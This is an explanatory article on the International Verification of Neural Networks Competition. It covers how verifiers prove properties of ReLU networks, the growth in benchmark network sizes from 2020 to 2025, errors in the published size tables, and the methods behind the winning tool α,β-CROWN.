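# The scaling record of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, 2020 to 2025

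## What the competition asks a verifier to do, and why size alone does not set the cost

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest, held since 2020, between programs that try to prove facts about neural networks. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. The network may still give bad answers on other inputs, and a change to an input too small for a person to notice can alter the output completely. This matters when a network reads road signs or advises a pilot. A verification tool, or verifier, takes a network and a statement about its behaviour and tries to prove that the statement holds for every input in a given range, which may contain infinitely many inputs.

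Each summer the organisers run the competing tools on a common set of such tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that the competition aims to compare methods objectively "in terms of scalability and speed". The competition's reports list each network's parameter count, a measure of its size, but this is only one of several things that determine how long a proof takes.

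### The verification problem

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state the problem as follows. The network is a function N that turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers N(x). A property consists of a set φ of allowed inputs and a set ψ of required outputs. The verifier has to show that

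for all x: if x is in φ, then N(x) is in ψ.

The negation of this statement is a claim that something exists:

there is an x in φ for which N(x) is not in ψ.

Such an x is a counterexample. The competition's files encode the negated form of the property, so the reports use SAT, for "satisfiable", to mean that a counterexample exists and the property is violated. UNSAT means that a tool has proved the property by showing that no counterexample can exist.

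The most common property in the competition is the robustness of an image classifier. The network gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest score. For an image x with correct class t, the allowed inputs are all images x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel value i, where ε is the perturbation radius. The required outputs are those in which class t scores higher than every other class. A counterexample is an allowed image on which some other class scores at least as high as t. With ten classes, a proof has to rule this out for each of the nine other classes.

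A different sort of property comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified an early neural network prototype of it in *Reluplex*. The prototype has 45 small networks, each of which takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder and returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and the rest for turns. The network advises the option with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Here φ is a five-dimensional box of dangerous situations, with no central example or radius. A counterexample is a situation in the box where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

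In the competition, an instance is one network with one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances that someone proposes together and the organisers score as a unit. The ACAS Xu benchmark pairs four properties with each of its 45 networks and six more properties with one network each, for a total of 186 instances (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

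On each instance, a tool can report that the property is proved, report that it is violated and supply a counterexample, or fail to answer because it gives up, crashes or reaches the time limit (a timeout). A tool is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it decides every instance, given enough time. A reported violation requires less trust in the tool than a reported proof, because anyone can check it by running the network on the counterexample.

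Searching for counterexamples directly is often quick. The standard method, the PGD (projected gradient descent) attack, starts from an allowed input and moves it step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. Finding a counterexample settles the instance, but a failed attack may have missed one. The harder part of a verifier's job is therefore to prove that no counterexample exists.

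### A proof on a network with two neurons

Most networks in the competition use the activation function ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when its input z is positive and passes z on unchanged. It is inactive when z is negative, and then it outputs 0. The following network has one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output y:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x anywhere in [−1, 1].

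The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. This is easy to see from the graph, where y is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x. A verifier cannot graph a function with thousands of inputs, so it uses bounds. If a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5), then y = a − b.

The cheapest method carries intervals from the input to the output:

- x lies in [−1, 1], so a lies in [0, 1].
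- x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so b lies in [0, 0.5].
- y = a − b is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1.

This bound is correct but useless, since 1 is above 0.6. It combines a = 1, which requires x = 1, with b = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5, because intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x.

Linear bounds keep some of that memory. Between −1 and 1 the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so a ≤ (x + 1)/2. For b a lower bound is needed, and there are two: b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5. Subtracting each in turn gives

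y ≤ (x + 1)/2 and y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5) = 1 − x/2.

The first of these limits rises with x and the second falls. They cross at x = 0.5, where both equal 0.75, so y ≤ 0.75 over the whole interval. The same lines cannot give a tighter bound, because x = 0.5, a = 0.75, b = 0 satisfies all of them. The bound has improved from 1 to 0.75 but is still above the required 0.6. Both calculations are forms of bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer. Neither has proved the property or shown it to be false.

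The remedy is to split the task on the sign of x:

- If x is in [−1, 0], then a = 0. Also x − 0.5 is in [−1.5, −0.5], which is negative throughout, so b = 0. Hence y = 0.
- If x is in [0, 1], then a = x exactly. The bound b ≥ x − 0.5 still holds, so y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Every allowed x falls into one of the two cases, and in both of them y is at most 0.5. The property is proved.

This procedure, called branch and bound, computes bounds, splits whatever remains undecided, and repeats until nothing is left. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, by Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), one team lists three components of its tool: a rule for choosing the next split, a method for computing bounds, and a search for counterexamples. The search played no part in the example because no counterexample existed. If the property had been y ≤ 0.4, trying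 x = 0.5 would have disproved it immediately.

Tighter bounds require fewer splits. With intervals alone, the case x in [0, 1] still gives only y ≤ 1, and a tool would have to split the range from 0.5 to 1 into pieces no wider than 0.1 to get a bound of 0.6 or less on each piece. The linear bound handled the same range in one step.

### What sets the number of cases

In the example, the input of each neuron can be negative or positive over [−1, 1]. Such neurons are called unstable, and they cause all the difficulty. A stable neuron is either always active or always inactive over the allowed inputs, so it is a linear function there. Once a tool has fixed every unstable neuron as active or inactive, the whole network is linear, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. There are 2ᵏ ways to fix k unstable neurons. Each ACAS Xu network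 has 300 ReLU neurons, so if all of them were unstable, there would be 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases.

That figure is an upper limit. The example has k = 2 and so four combinations, but only three can occur, because the fourth (first neuron inactive, second active) would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 at once. The proof needed only two cases, because the bounds were tight enough after a single split, even though the second neuron was still unstable in one case. Katz and colleagues found the same on the real ACAS Xu networks, where their method could ignore many of the neurons and so shrink the search by a factor of ten or more.

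The total work is roughly the number of cases times the work of bounding one case. Network size most directly affects the work per case. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that fully recomputing the bounds takes about 10 seconds per case for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Reusing earlier results cuts this to 0.3 seconds. These differences matter under a time limit, but they are small compared with the difference between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Three factors other than size have the most effect on the number of cases.

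The difficulty of verification also depends on the effective input dimension, the number of input values that may vary in an instance. This number can be far below the size of the input and is only loosely related to the size of the network. In the 2025 inventory by Kaulen and colleagues, the largest network of the TLL benchmark (synthetic networks with a lattice structure) has 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. The CIFAR-100 image classifiers have at most 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 free inputs. The dimension can also differ between instances that use the same network. The benchmark built on VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, contains instances in which a single pixel may change and others in which all 150,528 input values may change.

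With few free inputs, a tool can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving every range once produces 4 cases for two inputs and 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-100 image, which is why tools tend to split on neurons when the input is large. Few inputs also limit the number of cases a verifier needs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on each of which it is linear, and a verifier never needs more cases than there are regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the number of regions as at most of the order of n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the number of neurons per hidden layer, ℓ − 1 the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. The width is the base of this expression, and the depth and input dimension are in the exponent. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons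 has at most 5,051 regions, because each neuron switches along a straight line and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 pieces. Counting every on/off combination of the neurons, regardless of input dimension, gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Froese and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do essentially better than going through the regions, provided the exponential time hypothesis holds (a standard conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability is).

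The perturbation radius matters because bounds loosen as the allowed set grows. If a bound on some neuron has the linear form c + a₁x₁ + … + a_d·x_d, its smallest value over all inputs within ε of a point x̂ is its value at x̂ minus ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|). The subtracted term grows with the radius and also with the number of inputs that can move. The two-neuron network shows the effect if one takes x = 0.25 as the starting point and lets the radius grow, with the property y ≤ 0.6 as before:

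| Radius around x = 0.25 | Allowed x | Unstable neurons | Best linear bound on y | Proved without a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [0.05, 0.45] | 0 | 0.45 | yes |
| 0.3 | [−0.05, 0.55] | 2 | 0.504 | yes |
| 1 | [−0.75, 1.25] | 2 | 0.781 | no |

The network is the same in every row. At radius 0.3 both neurons are unstable, but over such a short range that the bounds lose almost no precision, so the number of unstable neurons is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from running five verifiers on 225 purpose-built instances and two older benchmarks. The share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often the tools timed out, as long as the classifier's margin (the correct class's lead over its nearest rival) responded to only a few of the inputs.

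Training affects how hard a network is to verify because it sets the weights, which determine which neurons are unstable and how loose the bounds become. Some training methods optimize for tight bounds as well as correct answers. The CORA benchmark isolates the effect of training. For each of three image datasets, it includes three networks with the same design, seven layers of 250 neurons, and the same number of parameters. One was trained by the standard method and the other two by methods meant to make verification easier. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) places the practical limit of branch and bound at networks trained without regard to verification, because in those networks too few branches close early and the number of branches grows exponentially.

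Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no sound and complete tool can run in polynomial time on every instance. This worst-case result does not establish whether the properties people want to check are hard to verify on the networks they train.

Katz and colleagues announced the result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and showed that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer. They also showed that it becomes polynomial once the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, however many other parts the network has. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) includes a proposition that verification also takes polynomial time for networks one neuron wide, at any depth.

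Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that small random changes to all the weights do not make exact verification efficient for every starting network. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The competition does include some worst-case material: the SAT ReLU benchmark turns random logical formulas with 2 to 100 variables into small ReLU networks. But *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* describes the competition's first five years as focused on rather easy instances, which tools solve within tens of seconds. If that is right, a high rate of solved instances is weaker evidence about hard networks than it appears.

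### Why the competition exists and what an edition consists of

By 2020, researchers were publishing dozens of papers a year on neural network verification. Many introduced a new method together with new test problems, so authors could tune the method to the problems. Brix and colleagues explain that practitioners found it increasingly hard to tell which tool to use. The competition was a response to this, and they list four goals for it: common file formats, fair comparison of tools, some influence on future research, and a yearly meeting for researchers.

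The first edition was a friendly competition with no winner. Eight teams ran their own tools on their own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so nobody could compare the running times. From 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. They also set standard file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties, so that any tool could in principle read any benchmark.

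An edition now takes about half a year. In 2026 the organisers called for participants in February and settled the rules with them between March and May. Research groups and companies proposed benchmarks from April to June, and the participants voted on which ones should count towards the main ranking. Teams submitted their tools by mid-July. The organisers then ran each tool on its benchmarks and presented the results on 24 July at the Symposium on AI Verification in Lisbon, and a written report followed in November. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the 30 benchmarks contained 3,618 instances. Running one tool on every instance for the full time limit would have taken 147.5 hours, a little over six days.

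## Inventory of network sizes, input sizes and architectures by year

Between 2020 and 2022, the largest network in the competition grew from under one million parameters to 138 million. That network, the image classifier VGGNet16, has been included every year since, and the published size tables list none larger. Input sizes kept rising until 2024.

| Year | Benchmarks, without unscored ones | Largest parameter count | Greatest depth | Largest input (number of values) |
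|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 855,600 | 8 | 3,072 |
| 2021 | 8 | 42,059,431 (sparse) | 18 | 3,072 |
| 2022 | 12 | 138,356,520 | 27 | 150,528 |
| 2023 | 10 | 138 million | not published | 150,528 |
| 2024 | 20 | 138 million | not published | about 1.2 million |
| 2025 | 25 | 138 million | not published | about 1.2 million |

The parameter counts and depths for 2020 to 2022 come from the review of the first three editions by Brix and colleagues. VGGNet16 is again the largest network in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), and the report for 2025 by Kaulen and colleagues. Ladner and colleagues repeat the figure of 138 million parameters for 2026, but their size table omits that year's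 five new benchmarks, which may include a larger network.

The review does not define depth. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) counts 21 layers in the largest of that year's CIFAR-100 classifiers, so the depth of 27 must come from another network or another way of counting.

The largest inputs of 2020 and 2021 are CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. In 2022 the properties for VGGNet16 let at most about 95,000 of its 150,528 input values vary, because larger properties caused trouble for the program that read the specification files. Properties over the whole image followed in 2023. The input of 1.2 million values belongs to the Collins Aerospace benchmark, which the organisers first scored in 2024. It could be a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels, which would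 have 1,228,800 values, but the size tables leave the benchmark's application blank.

The largest parameter count rose by a factor of 162 from 2020 to 2022. Most of the rise came in 2021, from database networks whose weights are nearly all zero. Without them, the 2021 maximum would have been lower than that of 2020, because the next largest scored network, a classifier of handwritten digits, has only 532,490 parameters.

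The maximum is also far from typical. One of the 25 size entries for 2025, for an object detector, is wrong. Among the other 24 benchmarks, the largest network has at most one million parameters in 12, between 1.1 and 7.4 million in 8, and more than ten million in 4. The largest network in the median 2025 benchmark is therefore about the size of the largest network of 2020.

### What the largest parameter counts consist of

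The four benchmarks with more than ten million parameters in 2025 are VGGNet16, an image generator (cGAN), the two-level lattice networks (TLL) and the database networks (NN4Sys). Of these, only VGGNet16 has more than 308 inputs. The table below compares the largest networks with some smaller ones.

| Network | Parameters | Neurons | Inputs | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 13.6 million | 150,528 | standard image classifier |
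| cGAN, largest | 68 million | not published | 5 | two networks joined end to end |
| TLL, largest | 67 million | about 16,000 | 2 | mostly zero weights |
| Database index of 2021, largest | 42 million | not published | 1 | mostly zero weights |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, largest in 2025 | 3.8 million | 286,820 | 3,072 | close to a standard design |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | not published | about 1.2 million | largest input |
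| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | not published | 3,072 | much reduced design |

The ratio of parameters to neurons depends on the layer type. A fully connected layer has many parameters per neuron because each neuron has its own weight for every value in the previous layer. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position of an image, so it has many neurons per parameter. VGGNet16 has about twice as many parameters as the largest TLL network but roughly 850 times as many neurons. The neuron count is often the better indicator of how hard a network is to verify, because a verifier may split the problem into cases at each ReLU neuron.

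A TLL network computes linear functions of its input, takes the minimum within each of several groups of these functions, and returns the largest of these minima. In the natural layout, each group has its own path through the network. Many tools accept only ordinary fully connected networks, so the proposer stacked the paths into shared layers and gave the missing connections zero weights.

As a made-up example, suppose 64 paths each pass 64 values to 64 neurons. Separately, they need 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 weights. Stacked into one layer, they become 4,096 neurons that each read 4,096 values, which takes 16,777,216 weights, of which 63 in every 64 are zero. The stacked layer computes the same function with 64 times as many parameters.

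The database networks of 2021 grew in a similar way. A learned index is a network that predicts where in a database a given key is stored. The original design has two stages, with a switch that uses the first stage's output to pick one of many second-stage networks. Verifiers could not handle the switch, so the proposers merged everything into one network with hand-made layers. The ONNX format has no direct way to store a sparse matrix, so the files contain every zero. Bak and colleagues give the size of the larger networks as 336.5M before compression and 790k after. A 790-kilobyte file has room for about 100,000 eight-byte numbers, so very few of the 42 million entries can carry information. A tool that skips the zeros has a much smaller problem to solve than the parameter count suggests, while one that stores them is tested mainly on memory.

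The description of the cGAN benchmark does not mention such padding. In each network, a generator turns a distance and four noise values into a camera image of a vehicle at that distance, and a discriminator estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The image, of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, is only an intermediate result. The allowed inputs form a five-dimensional box, which has few enough dimensions for a tool to split on the inputs.

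The Collins Aerospace network has two inputs for every three parameters, a much higher ratio than in a TLL network, so no single ranking by size would compare the two sensibly.

### Which designs the benchmarks cover

The first edition had only fully connected and convolutional networks. The next table gives what each later edition added to the scored benchmarks.

| Year | New kinds of layer | New functions | New applications |
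|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | fully connected, convolutional | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | image classification, collision avoidance |
| 2021 | residual, pooling | none | database indexing |
| 2022 | batch normalisation, transposed convolution | softmax | image segmentation, predictive maintenance, cardinality estimation, reinforcement learning |
| 2023 | attention, binarised convolution | sign, sine, cosine, square | image generation, power grids, traffic signs |
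| 2024 | none | leaky ReLU, clipping | object detection, text classification, stability of controllers |
| 2025 | none | none | malware classification, safety certificates for controllers, tests of the verifiers themselves |

A residual connection adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output. Pooling replaces a patch of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped curves. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities.

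The added functions matter because fixing each neuron as active or inactive works only for functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. A sigmoid or a sine is curved everywhere, so a tool must enclose it between straight lines, and each split narrows the gap between the lines without closing it.

The power grid benchmark ml4acopf introduced sine and cosine. A small ReLU network predicts how much each generator should produce, and further layers compute how far the prediction violates the grid's physical limits. These layers use trigonometric functions because the equations for alternating current contain them. The proposers put these calculations inside the network because the VNN-LIB format could not express them, so the inventory counts part of the property as part of the network. For a similar reason, LinearizeNN, a benchmark on steering an aircraft along a taxiway, has an extra connection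 that copies the inputs to the output. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one property, so later benchmarks will have less need for such workarounds.

In the traffic-sign networks, nearly every weight is either +1 or −1. The largest has 1,775,264 parameters, of which 2,368 are ordinary real numbers. The others need one bit each, about 222 kilobytes in total. Designers binarise networks to run them on small devices. The sign function that produces the ±1 values is awkward for a verifier because it jumps at zero.

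Vision transformers mix information from all parts of an input through a mechanism called attention, which multiplies computed values with one another and passes the result through softmax. The team that proposed the vision transformer benchmark considered such networks hard to verify, so it made its two networks shallow and narrow. One has two layers and the other has three, each with three attention heads, and they classify 60 and 62 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

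The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation computed from each input, so a verifier has to bound a quotient of two quantities that both vary with the input. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, which makes it a linear step. Some cGAN networks also contain transformer layers, but the size tables do not separate them from the convolutional ones.

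The YOLO benchmark uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2, with a much smaller network replacing its image-processing part. It takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, divides them into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell. The property holds if at least one box still detects the object under every allowed change to the image.

An architecture's presence in the inventory is weak evidence that verification tools can handle the version engineers use. VGGNet16 is the main exception, because its proposer adopted a well-known classifier for full-sized photographs.

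Coverage has also shrunk in some areas. In their three-year review, Brix and colleagues named image segmentation and object detection as underexplored. Object detection joined the scored benchmarks in 2024, but segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, was scored only in 2022. The competition grew from 20 to 25 benchmarks in 2025, but the five new ones added applications and no new kind of computation, since they use only ReLU networks of familiar types. The benchmark on the stability of controllers also became simpler that year. Its 2024 version contained the sine and cosine terms of a drone's equations of motion, which the 2025 version approximates with a small ReLU network.

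### Errors in the published size tables

The size tables in the yearly reports use three different units. From 2023 onwards they list parameter counts, which are easy to check for fully connected networks that the reports describe in enough detail. An ACAS Xu network with five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs has 13,305 parameters, and the tables list 13k. The two sizes of network in the CORA benchmark have 575,260 and 1,147,260 parameters, and the tables list 575k and 1.1M.

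The 2022 table counts neurons, but the 2021 table's "Largest NN" column has no unit, and its numbers appear to be file sizes. The largest handwritten-digit network of 2021 has 784 inputs, six layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. At four bytes each, its 532,490 parameters take 2,129,960 bytes, or 2.03 megabytes of 1,048,576 bytes, which matches the table's 2.03M. At eight bytes each, the database network's 42,059,431 parameters take 336.5 million bytes, which matches the table's 336.5M. Reading that entry as a parameter count would overstate the network's size eightfold. A footnote gives the network's compressed size as 1.79M, but according to the report's text, that figure belongs to the smaller database networks.

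A mix-up of bytes and parameters probably also explains the conflicting sizes reported for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers. Müller and colleagues give 10.1 and 15.2 million parameters for the medium and large CIFAR-100 networks and 14.4 million for the TinyImageNet network. From 2024 the tables list 2.5, 3.8 and 3.6 million, although according to the text the organisers reused the 2022 networks. Each older figure is four times the newer one, and a parameter in the usual 32-bit format takes four bytes. If the older figures do count bytes, the largest CIFAR-100 network of 2022, listed with 31.6 million parameters, had about 7.9 million.

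The 2025 table's entry for YOLO is wrong. It lists 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. Most of this appears to be copied from the database benchmark, which the same table lists with 33,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. YOLO's input is an image of 3 × 52 × 52 values, which makes 8,112 inputs. The 2026 benchmark statistics also count only one network under YOLO, and one network cannot have a range of sizes. The error first appeared in the 2024 report, before the organisers had received a description of the benchmark. The 2025 report repeated it next to a description that contradicts it, and it appeared again in 2026. The entry is therefore not reliable evidence that the competition included an object detector with 37 million parameters.

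The column for the effective input dimension is unreliable too. Several entries since 2023 seem to give the whole input instead of the part that may vary:

- For the networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, the 2022 table has 2 to 200 inputs and the later ones have 400 to 800. The text still describes robustness properties that change between 2 and 16 values.
- The distribution-shift benchmark has 792 inputs in the table. According to the description, the image stays fixed, and an image of a handwritten digit has 784 values. That leaves eight that can vary.
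- TinyImageNet has 9,408 inputs in the table and images of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values in the text. Since 9,408 is 56 × 56 × 3, the network may read a cropped image.

The size table for 2026 also has outdated labels. It lists nine benchmarks in the extended track, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to score, but the statistics a page earlier list seven of the nine in the regular track. None of these errors affects the maximum of 138 million parameters, which the description of VGGNet16 confirms every year.

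### What submission and entry show

The inventory includes every proposed network, even if no tool can decide any of its instances. It therefore records what people wanted to verify. The VGGNet16 benchmark, for example, "tries to scale up the size of networks being analyzed", according to its proposer.

In 2020 only one of eight teams took part in all three benchmark categories, and tools entered an average of 3.0 of the 5 benchmarks. By 2022 the average was 7.3 of 13. In 2025 all seven tools entered ACAS Xu, whose networks have 13,000 parameters, while four entered VGGNet16 and two entered the Collins Aerospace benchmark. A tool needs to support a benchmark's layers and file to enter, but it can still time out on every instance.

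## Which tools led, and by what methods

The verifier α,β-CROWN has won every edition of the competition from 2021 to 2026. The 2020 edition had no ranking. A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign now leads the verifier's development. The table gives the top scores since 2023, using the regular track in years with two tracks.

| Year | First | Second | Third | Highest possible score |
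|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN 930.9 | Marabou 594.1 | PyRAT 585.5 | 1,000 |
| 2024, first ranking | α,β-CROWN 1,200.0 | PyRAT 1,000.8 | Marabou 751.0 | 1,200 |
| 2024, corrected | α,β-CROWN 1,200.0 | NeuralSAT 1,113.1 | PyRAT 1,000.8 | 1,200 |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN 1,566.9 | NeuralSAT 1,430.2 | PyRAT 1,228.4 | 1,600 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN 2,344.0 | Vibecheck 2,278.6 | PyRAT 1,813.6 | 2,400 |

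A tool earns up to 100 points on each benchmark, in proportion to the best result any tool achieved on it. To get a high total, a tool must therefore enter most benchmarks and perform well on them. The runner-up's score rose from 64 percent of the winner's in 2023 (Marabou) to 97 percent in 2026 (Vibecheck).

The 2024 competition has two rankings because NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, at first scored zero. It reported its counterexamples in a format that the scoring program did not accept, and the program treated them as wrong answers. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT proved 138 properties but received 46 penalties, which makes 1,380 − 6,900 = −5,520 points, and a negative total counts as zero. Brix and colleagues added the corrected ranking in an appendix and attribute the change to the output format. The correction must have covered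 more than the format, because the first ranking has NeuralSAT results on only eight benchmarks, which could earn at most 800 points, and its corrected score of 1,113.1 requires points on all twelve.

Kaulen and colleagues also give two rankings for 2025, which differ in how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. The table uses the stricter ranking. In the other, which allows a small tolerance for rounding errors, α,β-CROWN gets the full 1,600 points, NeuralSAT 1,360.1 and PyRAT 1,218.5. The first four places are the same in both rankings.

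### Rented machines and the move to GPUs

From 2023 to 2026, teams could choose among the same three equally priced Amazon Web Services (AWS) machines. Those with a graphics processor (GPU), which performs many similar calculations at once, had fewer general-purpose processor cores.

| AWS machine | Virtual processor cores | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G with 24 GB |
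| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100 with 16 GB |

No team chose the p3 machine from 2023 to 2026. Two of seven tools ran on the g5 machine in 2023, four of eight in 2024, four of seven in 2025 and ten of thirteen in 2026. Tools on the g5 machine took the first eight places in 2026, whereas tools without a GPU had taken second and third place in 2023.

These counts somewhat overstate the use of GPUs. NeVer2's team chose the g5 machine in 2024 but describes the tool as running on CPUs. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, moved to the g5 machine in 2025 but used the GPU only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees.

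PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, switched to the GPU machine in 2026. The switch made it faster but less rigorous, because its developers claim protection against floating-point rounding errors only for calculations on CPUs.

### How α,β-CROWN computes and tightens its bounds

The name α,β-CROWN combines the names of several methods that the team has added to one program over the years. The two-neuron network from the first section is enough to show what each of them does. In that network,

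y = a − b, with a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.5) and x in [−1, 1],

and the property to prove is y ≤ 0.6.

**Linear bounds with optimised slopes (α-CROWN).** The tool works backwards from the output. In y = a − b, an upper limit on y requires an upper limit on a and a lower limit on b. The tool replaces each neuron with a suitable straight line. In a deeper network it repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs are left. The upper line for a is (x + 1)/2. For b there are many possible lower lines, because b ≥ α(x − 0.5) holds for every slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting both lines gives

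y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

The largest value of the right-hand side over [−1, 1] is 1 for α = 0, 1.5 for α = 1, and 0.75 for α = 0.5. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so α-CROWN starts with initial slopes and improves them by gradient steps, as training improves a network's weights. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid limit, so the tool can stop at any point without risking a false proof. α-CROWN optimises the limits on the hidden layers together with the limit on the output.

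**Split constraints inside the bounds (β-CROWN).** Suppose that the tool splits on the second neuron and looks at the case where it is inactive. Then b = 0 and x ≤ 0.5. The linear bound becomes y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which still reaches 1, at x = 1. But x = 1 does not belong to this case. To use that information, β-CROWN adds a multiple of the constraint to the bound:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β(0.5 − x), with β ≥ 0.

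Within this case, 0.5 − x is never negative, so the limit remains valid when the term is added. Setting β to 0.5 cancels the terms in x and lowers the limit from 1 to 0.75. The tool optimises the β values and the slopes together, using gradient steps.

In this small network it could have shortened the range of x. But a split deep inside an image classifier restricts a combination of thousands of pixels, which cannot be expressed as a smaller range for any one pixel. Verifiers usually handle such a restriction by solving a linear program for each case. β-CROWN instead uses arithmetic that a GPU can do for many cases at once.

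**Cutting planes (GCP-CROWN and BICCOS).** The bounds so far treat each neuron separately. They allow x = 0.5, a = 0.75 and b = 0, although the real network has a = 0.5 at that point. A cutting plane, or cut, is an additional inequality that holds for the real network but excludes such false points. One example is

a ≤ (x + 1)/3 + 2b/3.

This holds for every x in [−1, 1]. It excludes the false point, since the right-hand side there is only 0.5. Subtracting b from both sides and using b ≥ x − 0.5 gives

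y ≤ (x + 1)/3 − b/3 ≤ (x + 1)/3 − (x − 0.5)/3 = 0.5.

The property is proved without any split. GCP-CROWN is the method for including such inequalities in bound propagation.

Solvers for mixed integer programs (optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers) can generate useful cuts, but they become slow on large networks. BICCOS, which the team added in 2024, derives cuts from cases that the tool has already settled. For example, the tool may have shown that no counterexample exists in which neurons 3 and 17 are both active. If z is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the inequality z₃ + z₁₇ ≤ 1 applies this result to all remaining cases. Before recording a cut, BICCOS tries to remove neurons from it, because a cut that involves fewer neurons rules out more cases.

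**Splitting on other functions (GenBaB).** ReLU neurons are naturally split at zero, but curved functions have no natural split point, so GenBaB has to choose where to split as well as which neuron to split. For the square function, the line joining the two ends of an interval of width w lies at most w²/4 above the curve. Halving the interval cuts this maximum error by three quarters, for example from 1 on [−1, 1] to 0.25 on each half.

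According to Brix and colleagues, α,β-CROWN could split only ReLU networks until 2023, when it was extended beyond ReLU. That extension made it the only tool to score on the power grid benchmark that year. GenBaB refined the choice of splits in 2024.

The team added clipping (Clip-and-Verify) in 2025. A linear bound that fails to prove the property for a whole region may still prove it for part of the region, and clipping removes that part. In the example, slope 0 gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which proves the property for x ≤ 0.2. Slope 1 gives y ≤ 1 − x/2, which proves it for x ≥ 0.8. Only the values of x between 0.2 and 0.8 remain. The first neuron is always active there, which gives y ≤ 0.5, so the proof again needs no split.

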